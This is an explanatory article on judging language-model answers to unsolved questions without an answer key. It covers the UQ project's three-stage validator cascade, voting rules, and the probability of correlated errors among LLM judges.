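# Validating model answers without ground truth: cycle consistency, fact and logic checks, repeated judgments and unanimous voting

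## Background: judging an answer when nobody knows the right one

Oracle-free validation means testing an answer without access to the right one. It became a practical concern for language models when people began asking them unsolved questions. One such question, for example, was posted in April 2013 on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site. The user wanted a new proof of a known theorem about the dimension of a ring (a system, like the integers, in which one can add, subtract and multiply). The proof had to avoid prime ideals, which the textbook definition of that dimension uses. Readers have given the question 873 votes, and UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, the website of a research project on such questions, lists it as unsolved. A current model will write pages of argument in reply within minutes, but an algebraist might need a day to read them properly. Before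 anyone knows whether the proof works, someone has to decide whether to spend that day reading it.

The usual ways of grading a model need ground truth, a trusted record of the right answer. Exact matching compares the model's final answer with a stored one, an answer key does the same for a whole exam, and a test suite runs a program on inputs for which somebody has written down the right outputs. The algebra question has no such record. A record of only the final line would not help, because everybody agrees that the theorem is true, and good and bad proofs both end by stating it.

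### The oracle problem

Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem, and they faced it long before language models existed. The oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To confirm that this is correct, the oracle needs some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year (it is divisible by 100 but not by 400). The calendar's rules provide the answer here, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

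Software testers have partial ways to check an output when they don't know the right one. An assertion states a condition that any right output must meet. For example, any year that a leap-year function reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. A metamorphic relation states how the results of two runs should be related. For example, a leap-year function should return the same value each time someone enters the same year. In differential testing, a tester compares the outputs of two programs that are meant to agree and investigates any difference as a possible bug. None of these methods establishes that an output is right. A broken function that returns "false" for every year passes both the assertion and the repeat test. Checks on model answers have the same limit. Some wrong answers will pass even when we check whether the answer fits its question, whether it contains errors, and whether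 several judgments of it agree.

A language model can also serve as the oracle, reading an output and judging it. In just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle had no specification to check against, which leaves less to support its verdict when someone disputes it. Asking a second model may not solve this problem. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that another model's answer is external but not independent, because both models tend to go wrong by the same mechanism.

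Formal proof in mathematics is a strong exception, and its use is growing fast. A proof assistant such as Lean mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Translating proofs into such a language used to be slow, expert work, but AI systems can now do it at scale, according to a November 2026 issue of Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*. According to the dispatch, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November the company could do the same in 30 hours. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) could therefore test AI systems on 68 open problems with formal verification of every solution (63 of the problems remain open).

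Even then, somebody must check that the formal statement matches the question. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. They found that many of the listed statements are flawed when read literally, so a machine can prove what is written without solving the problem Erdős meant.

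Many answers also come without a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean certificates for 42% of the problems, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Outside mathematics and programming, there is often nothing to formalize, as when a reader wants to identify a novel half remembered from childhood.

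### How to score a validator

A candidate answer is one that a model has produced and that nobody yet knows to be right or wrong. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents the missing oracle as a function O(Q, C), which returns 1 if candidate C fully and correctly answers question Q, and 0 otherwise. A validator is a stand-in for O. It sees the question and the candidate but not the ground truth, and it accepts or rejects the candidate. The candidates it accepts form the accepted set.

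Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions and 100 of the answers are correct. A validator sorts them as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all candidate answers that are correct (100 / 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of correct answers that the validator accepts (60 / 100, or 60%). The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (90 / 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (60 / 150, or 40%).

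The last two are easy to confuse. This validator rejects nine out of ten wrong answers, yet most of the answers it accepts are wrong, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones nine to one before validation.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here. The validator gets 60 + 810 = 870 verdicts right, an accuracy of 87%. A validator that rejects everything without reading it gets 900 right, an accuracy of 90%. This useless procedure scores three points higher, even though the answers the first validator accepts are four times as likely to be correct as those in the original set.

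This happens with real validators too. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies benchmarks made of sentence pairs, in which one sentence is supposed to be acceptable and the other not. The validator has to find the faulty pairs. On a Quebec French benchmark, models that had to choose the better sentence reached 90 to 92% agreement but caught only 38 to 46% of the faulty pairs. Agreement was high because the models nearly always chose the sentence labeled acceptable, and most of the labels were right.

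A better summary is the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-accept rate. In the example it is 60% / 10% = 6. It feeds into a simple form of Bayes' rule:

odds after acceptance = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. Before the check they are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The check accepts 60% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 6 and makes them 6 to 9. So 6 of every 15 accepted answers are correct, which is the 40% precision in the table.

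Under this rule, precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of the candidates are correct, the same validator turns odds of 1 to 99 into 6 to 99, and precision falls to about 6%. If 20% are correct, precision is 60%. A base rate of 20% is plausible for research mathematics. Son and colleagues cite two mathematicians who worked with ChatGPT on an optimization problem in 2025 and judged about 80% of its arguments incorrect.

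The same rule gives the likelihood ratio needed to reach a target precision. To get 90% precision from a base rate of 10%, the odds that an answer is right must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 81. With recall still at 60%, the validator could accept only about 7 of the 900 wrong answers.

The likelihood ratio probably varies with the question, although the analysis above treats it as a fixed property of the validator. Models may give more convincing wrong answers to hard questions, which would raise the false-accept rate where the base rate of correct answers is lowest.

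In real use, most of the table stays empty. The system that Feng and colleagues used on the Erdős problems had a built-in verifier, which kept 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of those. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 that solved the problem as intended, so precision was 31.5% or 6.5%, depending on the definition of "correct". The team used a verifier because it couldn't grade the output on all 700 problems, so the study doesn't report recall, and the number of good answers the verifier rejected is unknown.

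### Precision or recall

A validator can usually be made stricter at the price of losing correct answers. Suppose a strict version of the invented one accepts 20 of the 100 correct answers and 9 of the 900 wrong ones. Precision rises from 40% to 69%, and recall drops from 60% to 20%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much expert time is available. If an expert needs one day per answer and picks at random from whatever the screen lets through, the expected yield is this:

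| Expert time | Correct answers found, no screen | Lenient validator | Strict validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| 150 days | 15 | 60 | 20 |

If the expert has 30 days, the strict validator is much better. The lenient validator accepts 40 more correct answers, but the expert won't have time to read most of them. With 150 days, the lenient validator is better, because the expert finishes the strict validator's 29 answers in a month and then has nothing left to read.

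Screens for unsolved questions are mostly in the first position. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts precision first because every wrong answer that gets through uses up expert attention. Its second reason is that unsolved questions often look easier than they are, so models tend both to write promising wrong answers and to approve them, and a screen has to counteract that.

Recall matters more when the next check is easy to run and reliable. If Lean or a good test suite will check whatever passes the screen, a wrong answer wastes some computing time, but a correct answer that the screen rejects may be lost for good. Recall also matters more when correct answers are so rare and valuable that missing one is worse than reading a hundred bad ones. Nie and colleagues accept that no single setting is best and that the choice depends on cost and on how well the user can tolerate each kind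 of error. Precision alone would be as easy to game as accuracy, because a validator that accepts one safe answer and rejects the other 999 has a precision of 100%.

### The UQ project

The combination of checks examined here comes from UQ ("Unsolved Questions"), a project led from Stanford University. Nie and colleagues wanted a benchmark that was both hard and realistic. Exam questions can be made very hard, but somebody already knows the answers and nobody needs them. Questions from ordinary users are realistic but mostly easy. Questions that people have asked in earnest and nobody has answered tend to be both hard and realistic, but they have no answer key.

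The team started from about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites. Simple rules cut these to 33,916 by keeping only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had enough views and votes for their site. Language models then reduced the pool to 7,685. One model attempted each question, and a second estimated how likely the attempt was to be correct and how likely an expert was to solve the question. A question stayed in only if the first estimate averaged 40% or less, the second averaged 70% or less, and the question was judged well defined, answerable in principle and objective. Human reviewers cut the pool to 500, although on several of the busiest sites this mostly meant taking the unanswered questions with the most votes.

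Of the 500 questions, 395 are in science. Most of those are mathematical, with 200 from MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, and 108 from Mathematics Stack Exchange. Another 52 questions are about technology and 35 are about science fiction and fantasy. The rest cover puzzles, history, mythology, role-playing games and finance.

This way of choosing questions deliberately lowers the base rate of correct answers. The average estimated chance that the first model's attempt was correct fell from 51% before the language-model filter to 14% after it. Those are one model's estimates of another model's work, and stronger models will do better, but a validator for UQ has to handle a pool of mostly wrong answers. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be unsolved only because they lacked attention, not because they are difficult, and Feng and colleagues concluded much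 the same about the Erdős problems that their system resolved.

To screen the answers, the UQ team built a cascade, a sequence of checks in which an answer must pass each one to reach the next. Its three stages test whether the answer fits the question, whether it contains errors, and whether it is correct and complete. Each stage requires a unanimous vote. The team calls this a "validator" rather than a "judge" or "verifier" because the main aim is to rule out wrong answers, not to prove right ones. They acknowledge that such validators are often wrong. They could not measure how often on the 500 questions themselves, so they used exam questions whose answers they knew but withheld from the validators.

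## How each check and the three-stage cascade work

The UQ validator consists of ordinary prompts. A language model, the judge, receives a question, a candidate answer and written instructions, and ends its reply with a yes or a no. In Nie and colleagues' baseline, which uses the simplest prompt they tried, the judge decides only whether the answer is correct. Their full validator uses three longer prompts, one for each stage of the cascade.

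The prompts are the same for every subject. Nie and colleagues wanted a single validator for algebra, history and puzzles, so they left out rules that work in only one field, such as checking that the units in a physics formula match. They accept that this may make the validator weaker. The judge is a reasoning model rather than one specialized for web search, so it has to rely mostly on what it learned in training.

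### Cycle consistency

In the cycle consistency check, a model first reads the answer alone and infers what question it was meant to answer. The judge then receives the original question, the answer and the inferred question, and decides whether the answer is relevant. If the answer doesn't address what the user wanted, the inferred question should differ from the original.

For example, one UQ question, from MathOverflow, asks whether the plane can be colored with two colors so that every disk of radius 1 contains equal areas of both. The user mentions that a chessboard pattern works for squares instead of disks. Suppose a model replies with a careful proof of the chessboard case. Another model, reading only that proof, would infer a question about squares. A judge comparing the two questions could then see that the answer solves an easy problem whose solution the user already knew.

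The prompt for this comparison lists seven points. Three cover whether the two questions share a core topic, whether they share the same requirements, and whether answering one would effectively answer the other. The other four cover whether the answer addresses the main problem, covers the specific requirements, stays focused, and provides the kind of information the user was looking for. None of the seven covers whether the answer is true. An answer that the coloring exists and an answer that it doesn't both lead back to the same question, so both should pass, even though one of them must be wrong.

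The inference step is also very easy when an answer repeats the question, as model answers often do. If a model summarizes the user's question and then writes nonsense, the summary alone is enough to recover the question.

Short answers have the opposite problem. Some of UQ's science fiction questions describe a half-remembered story and ask for its title. The title alone would be a complete answer, but nobody could infer the question from it. The judge could still accept the title, because the judge also sees the answer and, under the prompt, "can" compare the two questions but doesn't have to. A judge that ignores the inferred question is judging relevance directly. How much the inferred question adds probably depends on how detailed it is, and Nie and colleagues did not publish the prompt that produces it.

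### The fact/logic check

In the fact/logic check, the judge looks for errors in the answer, ignoring typos. The prompt lists four kinds of error: incorrect facts, dates, numbers and formulas; faulty reasoning; misleading or incomplete explanations; and common misconceptions.

The prompt tells the judge to be strict about any factual error, calculation error or logical flaw, but to reject an answer only for "important" errors that would mislead the user. When unsure, the judge should "lean toward accepting statements unless they contain clear errors." The prompt also lists incomplete explanations among the things to look for, but the final verdict covers only errors and flaws, so an answer that makes three true remarks and never reaches a solution could pass.

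This check works well when an error is easy to confirm. In one example that Nie and colleagues published, OpenAI's model o3 wrote a five-step proof about continuous functions. The fourth step relied on the claim that any bounded continuous function can be approximated, equally closely everywhere, by functions that are zero outside a limited region. The judge's counterexample was the function that equals 1 everywhere on the number line. Any such approximation differs from it by 1 outside the limited region, however large that region is. The proof needed the claim, so the judge rejected the answer. A human reviewer approved the judge's reasoning.

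The same example shows that a rejection can discard useful work, because the check gives one verdict on the whole answer. The judge found the first three steps essentially correct. They prove the result only for functions that are themselves zero outside a limited region, but the user had also asked about that case and had proved only part of it. If the judge was right about those steps, the rejected answer contained a result the user wanted.

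A reference is much harder to check than a claim about functions. Suppose an answer cites a 1985 report by a regional museum. A judge that cannot look the report up will rarely be sure that it doesn't exist, and an unsure judge should lean toward accepting. The wording therefore favors invented references that sound plausible. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their validator may miss them, especially in fields such as history where an answer depends on its sources.

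### The correctness check

Only the correctness check requires the judge to decide whether the answer is right overall. Before giving a verdict, the judge should work out its own full or partial solution and compare the answer with it. The answer must be correct "in both process and conclusion", so a right result with a bad argument should fail.

The judge is also instructed to reject any answer that is partial, stays at a high level, lacks detail or contains any error. It should accept an answer only if it is "at least 95%". The printed sentence ends there without saying what the figure measures, but in one published verdict the judge treats it as meaning 95% correct. Puzzle answers are given some leeway on completeness.

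The judge must also reject an answer that only reports that the problem is open. That reply would be true for most UQ questions, so a model could give it for all 500 and be right nearly every time without helping anyone.

Requiring the judge to form its own solution makes sense for an exam question, because a judge that has solved the problem can spot a wrong answer even if each step looks fine. On an unsolved question, the judge probably can't solve the problem either, so it compares the answer with a guess. It may then reject a correct answer, or accept a wrong one because it made the same mistake. Such shared errors are a particular worry when the same model writes and judges the answer. Nie and colleagues used o3 to screen answers to the 500 questions, and some of those answers were o3's own.

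A claim that the judge can neither confirm nor refute should pass the fact/logic check but count against the answer in the correctness check, where the judge needs a positive reason to accept. The correctness check is therefore the main barrier against a plausible wrong answer. But its rules also reward detail, so an answer with an invented exact date and source will look more complete than one with the date marked as uncertain.

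### Repeated sampling and iterated reflection

Language models generate text partly at random, so a judge may accept an answer the first time and reject it the next. UQ gets more than one verdict from the same judge in two ways.

Repeated sampling means sending the same prompt in several separate calls, none of which has access to another's reasoning. If a proof has a subtle flaw that the judge detects only in some calls, a second or third call may find it. More calls will not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. For example, a judge that has learned the wrong date for a battle will probably confirm that date in every call.

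Iterated reflection continues the same conversation. After the judge gives its verdict, a short message prompts it to think twice, say whether it is still confident, and give a final decision. Because its earlier reasoning is still in the context, the judge can redo a calculation or reconsider an objection, but it can also just justify what it already wrote.

In the two examples of reflection that Nie and colleagues published, the judge mostly repeated itself. It gave the same counterexample three times for the proof about continuous functions. In a history example, discussed below, its second and third verdicts repeated the complaints of the first in fewer words. The three rejections in each example therefore amount to one judgment repeated, rather than three independent ones.

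The reflection prompt is also one-sided. It describes what to reply if the judge maintains an acceptance or changes to a rejection, but not if it changes from a rejection to an acceptance. This suggests that Nie and colleagues wanted reflection mainly to catch acceptances given too easily. However, a judge that has correctly accepted an answer may take the question "are you still confident?" as a hint that it made a mistake, and could then wrongly reject the answer.

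### Majority and unanimous voting

The validator can combine several verdicts by majority or unanimous voting. Under majority voting, it accepts an answer if more than half of the verdicts are positive, while unanimous voting requires all of them to be. With three verdicts, the two rules give different results only when exactly two are positive. With five, they differ when three or four are positive.

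Majority voting can correct both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. If the judge wrongly rejects a good answer on the first call, two later acceptances can still save it. Unanimous voting can correct only wrong acceptances, because every answer that passes would also have passed on the first verdict alone. Extra verdicts can therefore remove answers from the accepted set but never add any. This fits the UQ team's preference for precision over recall, as long as the extra verdicts remove mostly wrong answers.

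When the vote must be unanimous, the gap in the reflection prompt is harmless, because an answer the judge has rejected once fails even if the judge later accepts it. There is no need to ask again after a rejection, although UQ still collected all three verdicts in both published examples. Under majority voting the gap would matter, because a switch from rejection to acceptance could change the result.

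The votes can also come from different models. Nie and colleagues tried panels of three and five models, with both majority and unanimous voting. A panel can catch an error that one judge makes every time, if the other models don't make it too.

### The cascade, step by step

The default cascade puts these pieces together as follows:

1. A model infers a question from the answer alone. The judge compares it with the original question and gives three verdicts on relevance. If any verdict is no, the validator rejects the answer.
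2. The judge gives three verdicts on whether the answer is free of important errors. If any verdict is no, the validator rejects the answer.
3. The judge gives three verdicts on whether the answer is correct and complete. If any verdict is no, the validator rejects the answer.
4. An answer with nine yes verdicts joins the accepted set and goes to human reviewers.

Nine verdicts take ten model calls if the three relevance verdicts share one inferred question, and twelve if each has its own. Nie and colleagues also tested versions with one and five verdicts per stage, and a version in which o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran the full cascade and both had to accept the answer.

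Each stage's prompt includes the question and the answer but not the verdicts from earlier stages, so the judge in the correctness check isn't told that the answer has already passed twice. This is probably better, since that information might make the judge more lenient. Because the verdicts aren't shared, the order of the stages also makes little difference to which answers pass. An answer needs nine yes verdicts whichever check comes first. The order does affect the number of calls, since an answer that fails early needs fewer. It also affects which failures are recorded, because if an answer fails for irrelevance, there is no record of whether it would have failed for errors as well.

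Nie and colleagues describe each stage of the default cascade as using iterated reflection in their main text, but in the caption to their results table, the cascade with the same name uses repeated sampling. It is therefore unclear which method produced the published scores, though the published examples look like reflection because the judge refers back to its earlier verdicts. The difference matters because three separate readings can find three different errors, while a judge that reconsiders its own verdict may never look beyond its first objection.

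### An example: the first road from Sweden to Finland

In December 2020 a user of History Stack Exchange asked when and where the first overland road from Sweden to Finland was built. The well-known post road didn't qualify because it crossed the sea by way of the Åland islands. The road also had to have been built or improved on purpose, which ruled out paths that had slowly developed from hunting tracks.

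According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, the road ran around the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia and crossed the Torne River near the town of Tornio. The answer listed no single construction date because the Swedish state, which included Finland until 1809, had gradually extended its coastal road northward. It described a proper route as existing "certainly by the 18th century", with origins in the 17th. The answer included no sources.

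This answer passed cycle consistency because a model could infer most of the question from a few of its remarks alone. It begins by restating the question, and it later refers to the user's definition of a road and to one of the user's sources. It also passed the fact/logic check, because its claims are broad and cautious and so leave few clear errors to find.

The correctness check stopped the answer. In its first verdict, the judge agreed with the route and found the outline plausible. It objected that the answer narrowed the date only to a century, cited no evidence, and omitted two facts that would have narrowed it further: a regulation of 1622 on roadside inns and the road's inclusion in a postal decree of 1636. Asked to reconsider, the judge twice repeated that the answer was too vague. A human reviewer approved this reasoning.

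The two missing facts came from the judge's own attempt at a solution, and no later stage checks what a judge remembers. One of these facts is at least partly right. The Postal Museum's *King's Road*, a page on the history of the Finnish mail, dates the first ordinance on mail delivery to 20 February 1636. But it describes the first mail route to the east as crossing the Sea of Åland to Turku, which leaves some doubt about the judge's belief that the decree covered the northern road.

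The judge may have been wrong to require a definite date. According to the Postal Museum's *Ostrobothnian Coastal Road*, the road on the Finnish side "was built slowly during the 17th and 18th centuries", which is very close to what Gemini wrote. The rejection is defensible, because the user asked for a date and an answer with no sources is hard to trust. But if the road was built gradually, the judge rejected the answer partly because of an accurate description.

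UQ's *What was the first overland road from Sweden to Finland?* (2020) lists nine answers to the same question from o3 and other models. Six failed the validator, including a differently worded one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one had no verdict yet. The two that passed came from o3 and GPT-5, both OpenAI models.

The o3 answer on UQ includes most of what the judge found missing from Gemini's, such as the postal decree of 1636, but not the 1622 regulation on inns. It dates each section of the road, with the last one reaching Tornio in 1641–1642. It also cites a road ordinance of 25 May 1642, gives the archive number of a map, and ends with a list of five sources. The answer passed all three stages, but a human reviewer then rejected it, and UQ doesn't give the reason.

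In the GPT-5 answer, also on UQ, the route is the same, but a continuous road existed from the 1630s, and from 1638 at the latest. No human has checked this answer yet. The two answers can't both be right, because in o3's account the road did not reach Tornio until several years later. The validator accepted both. It judges each answer separately, so it could not detect the conflict.

Exact detail did not guarantee success. The answer from o3 Pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power, named the same coastal post road but failed. Still, the contrast between the Gemini and o3 answers suggests that the correctness check can favor a precise answer that a human later rejects over a vague one that is roughly true.

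### What each check can miss

The table below lists what each part of the cascade should catch and how its wording could lead it to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. The last two rows assume unanimous voting.

| Check | Wrong answers it should catch | Wrong answers that can pass | Correct answers it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle consistency | A solution to a different or easier problem | A relevant but false answer | A bare title or a single word, from which nobody could infer the question |
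| Fact/logic check | A false statement, a miscalculation or an invalid step | A fluent answer with invented references; an error-free answer that never reaches a solution | A sound main result with a faulty extension |
| Correctness check | A wrong conclusion; a partial or vague answer | A detailed answer that repeats the judge's own mistake | A range of dates where no exact date exists; a solution that contradicts the judge's wrong one |
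| Repeated sampling | An error that the judge notices only on some readings | An error that the judge overlooks every time | An answer that the judge rejects once by accident |
| Iterated reflection | An error that the judge notices on reconsidering | An error in a part of the answer that the judge never looks at again | An answer that the judge abandons only because of the request to think twice |

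## What probability theory predicts for chained checks and unanimous votes

An answer needs nine yes verdicts to pass the UQ cascade. The advantage of nine verdicts over one depends on how often the judge errs, and even more on whether it errs on the same answers each time.

### Unanimous votes with independent errors

The simplest assumption is that every correct answer has the same chance r of acceptance in each vote, every wrong answer has the same chance f, and the votes are independent. A correct answer then survives two votes with probability r × r, and n votes with probability r^n. A wrong answer survives n votes with probability f^n. If b is the base rate, the precision after n unanimous votes is

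precision = b r^n / (b r^n + (1 − b) f^n)

Each vote multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio r/f, so n votes multiply them by (r/f)^n.

Suppose 130 of 1,000 answers are correct, a base rate of 13%. In each vote the judge accepts 50% of the correct answers and 27% of the wrong ones. The expected results are:

| Unanimous votes | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Recall |
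|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 235 | 22% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 49% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 76% | 3% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 97% | 0.2% |

A single vote from this judge is weak evidence, but requiring five unanimous votes raises precision to about 76%. Reaching 90% takes seven votes, and that rejects all but one of the 130 correct answers. With nine votes, the accepted set is usually empty.

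Precision depends only on the ratio r/f, while recall depends only on r. A much more lenient judge, with r = 95% and f = 51.3%, has the same ratio and therefore the same precision in every row, but its recall is still 77% after five votes. So when all votes must be positive, a lenient judge is better than a strict one with the same ratio, because it rejects fewer correct answers at each vote.

### Majority voting and Condorcet's jury theorem

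The classic result on majority voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three voters are right (probability p^3) or exactly two are (probability 3p^2(1 − p)). The sum is 3p^2 − 2p^3. Subtracting p gives the gain over a single voter:

gain = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

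The gain is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it. As the number of voters grows, the share who are right approaches p, so the majority in a very large group is almost certainly right if p is above one half and almost certainly wrong if p is below it.

For a validator, we have to apply the theorem separately to correct and wrong answers. With f = 27%, a majority of three accepts 18% of the wrong answers and a majority of five accepts 13%. Recall stays at 50% because r is exactly at the threshold. Precision rises to 29% with three votes and 37% with five. Unanimous voting is more precise, but majority voting keeps all 65 correct answers. With 25 votes, the majority reaches 92% precision at the same 50% recall. In theory, this is far better than seven unanimous votes, which reach about the same precision with a recall below 1%.

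The calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same 27% chance of acceptance, but 27% is an average. Some wrong answers are obviously bad and almost never pass, while others are convincing and usually do. Suppose a wrong answer has a 70% chance of passing a single vote. A majority of three accepts it 78% of the time and a majority of five 84% of the time, so adding votes makes the error more likely to pass. The same is true of any wrong answer that a single judgment accepts more than half the time. Requiring a unanimous vote instead reduces this answer's chance of acceptance to 34% with three votes and 17% with five.

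Majority voting also makes a correct answer less likely to be accepted if a single judgment accepts it less than half the time, as may happen with an unfamiliar proof.

### When another vote or stage raises precision

Without independence, the formula with r^n and f^n no longer holds, but a simple condition does. Suppose the accepted set so far contains x correct and y wrong answers. A further vote or stage accepts a share r′ of those correct answers and a share f′ of those wrong ones. Precision was x / (x + y) and becomes r′x / (r′x + f′y). The new value is larger exactly when

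r′x (x + y) > x (r′x + f′y)

Cancelling the common terms leaves r′ > f′, so the extra check raises precision only if correct answers pass it at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the rates are equal, the check discards answers without raising precision.

In a chain, a check's usefulness depends on its acceptance rates among the answers that have already passed the earlier checks, and these can differ a lot from its rates in the original pool. Suppose a pool has 100 correct answers, 600 that are off topic and 300 that are plausible but wrong. A fact check accepts 80 of the correct answers, none of the off-topic ones and 270 of the plausible ones. Used alone, this check is useful because it accepts 80% of correct answers and only 30% of wrong ones.

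Now suppose a relevance check has already removed all 600 off-topic answers and kept everything else. Precision is then 100/400, or 25%. The fact check accepts 80% of the remaining correct answers and 90% of the remaining wrong ones, so precision falls to 80/350, or 23%. A check that looks good when tested alone can therefore lower precision when added to a cascade.

### Wrong answers that pass every time

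Repeated votes have a similar problem when some wrong answers fool the judge every time. Let s be the share of wrong answers that always pass. The rest pass each vote independently with probability g. The false-accept rate is then

f = s + (1 − s)g for one vote, and s + (1 − s)g^n for n unanimous votes

The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first does not change. Meanwhile, recall can never exceed r, its value after one vote, because unanimous voting only removes answers. These two facts give a ceiling:

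precision ≤ b r / (b r + (1 − b) s)

With b = 13% and r = 50% as before, if s = 5% of wrong answers always pass, precision cannot exceed 60%, regardless of the number of votes. Reaching 90% precision requires that fewer than about 0.8% of wrong answers always pass.

The ceiling assumes that the later votes lose no correct answers. How far the result falls below it depends on how the judge treats correct answers. The table compares three cases in which the judge has the same single-vote rates (r = 50%, f = 27%). In the middle case, 5% of the wrong answers always pass, while each correct answer still has an independent 50% chance of passing each vote. In the last case, 40% of the correct answers also always pass, and the other correct answers each have a one-in-six chance per vote.

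| Unanimous votes | Precision if all votes are independent | Precision if 5% of wrong answers always pass | Precision if 40% of correct answers also always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 49% | 23% | 49% |
| 5 | 76% | 8% | 54% |
| 9 | 97% | under 1% | 54% |

In the middle case, precision peaks at two votes, then falls below the 13% base rate by the fifth, because the votes keep removing correct answers while the convincing wrong ones stay. The last case is probably more realistic, since a judge that makes stable errors should also consistently accept some correct answers. In that case, precision levels off at about 54%, and recall stays near 40% instead of falling almost to zero.

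In the last case, precision at three votes is almost the same as under independence, so a short experiment can easily mislead. Only the recall (40% against 12.5%) or a longer series of votes would reveal the difference.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyzes this effect in police identity parades, where a witness tries to pick the offender out of a line of people. In its model, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But a small share of parades are biased, for example because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those each witness picks the suspect with 90% probability, guilty or not.

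If 1% of identity parades are biased and half of all suspects are guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Long runs of agreement are so unlikely in a fair parade that they suggest the parade was biased. A validator could fail in the same way on a question where the judge strongly favors a wrong answer.

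### Programs that fail together

Engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. If the programs failed independently, three or five mediocre ones could form a very reliable system. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why independent failures are unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

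Their argument rests on how difficult each input is. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If an engineer picks two programs at random and runs both on x, they both fail with probability θ(x)^2. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

probability that both fail = (average of θ)^2 + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected from independent coins.

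Small departures from independence matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one example, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. With independent failures, a majority vote of five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. If inputs vary modestly in difficulty, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. In another example, where most programs fail on the same few inputs, seven programs work best and adding more makes the system worse.

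The theory carries over to validators if we replace inputs with wrong answers and programs with votes. Let q be the chance that a particular wrong answer passes one vote, and let f be the average of q over wrong answers. Two votes both accept a random wrong answer with probability f^2 plus the variance of q. For n unanimous votes, the false-accept rate is the average of q^n, which is at least f^n. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves this for a model in which a common factor influences all the judges.

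The same inequality applies to correct answers, so shared judgments also raise the recall of a unanimous vote above r^n. Whether precision is higher or lower depends on which effect is stronger. Li and Hai prove that if the judges' errors are equally correlated on correct and wrong answers, each additional yes vote makes the answer more likely to be correct. If the correlation is stronger on wrong answers, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a split vote.

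*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies stock predictions from three language models, proves that the accuracy of a three-way majority vote also falls as the correlation between the voters rises. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 89.6% at zero correlation to 80% at full correlation. In the paper's model, a correlation of 0.5 already reduces it to 81.6%, which removes five sixths of the gain from voting.

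More voters don't remove the problem. In Li and Hai's model, an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one judge, ρ is the correlation between the judges' underlying scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit. Li and Hai measured a correlation of roughly 0.6 between models from different families. With ρ = 0.6 and p = 80%, the error falls only from 20% to about 14%.

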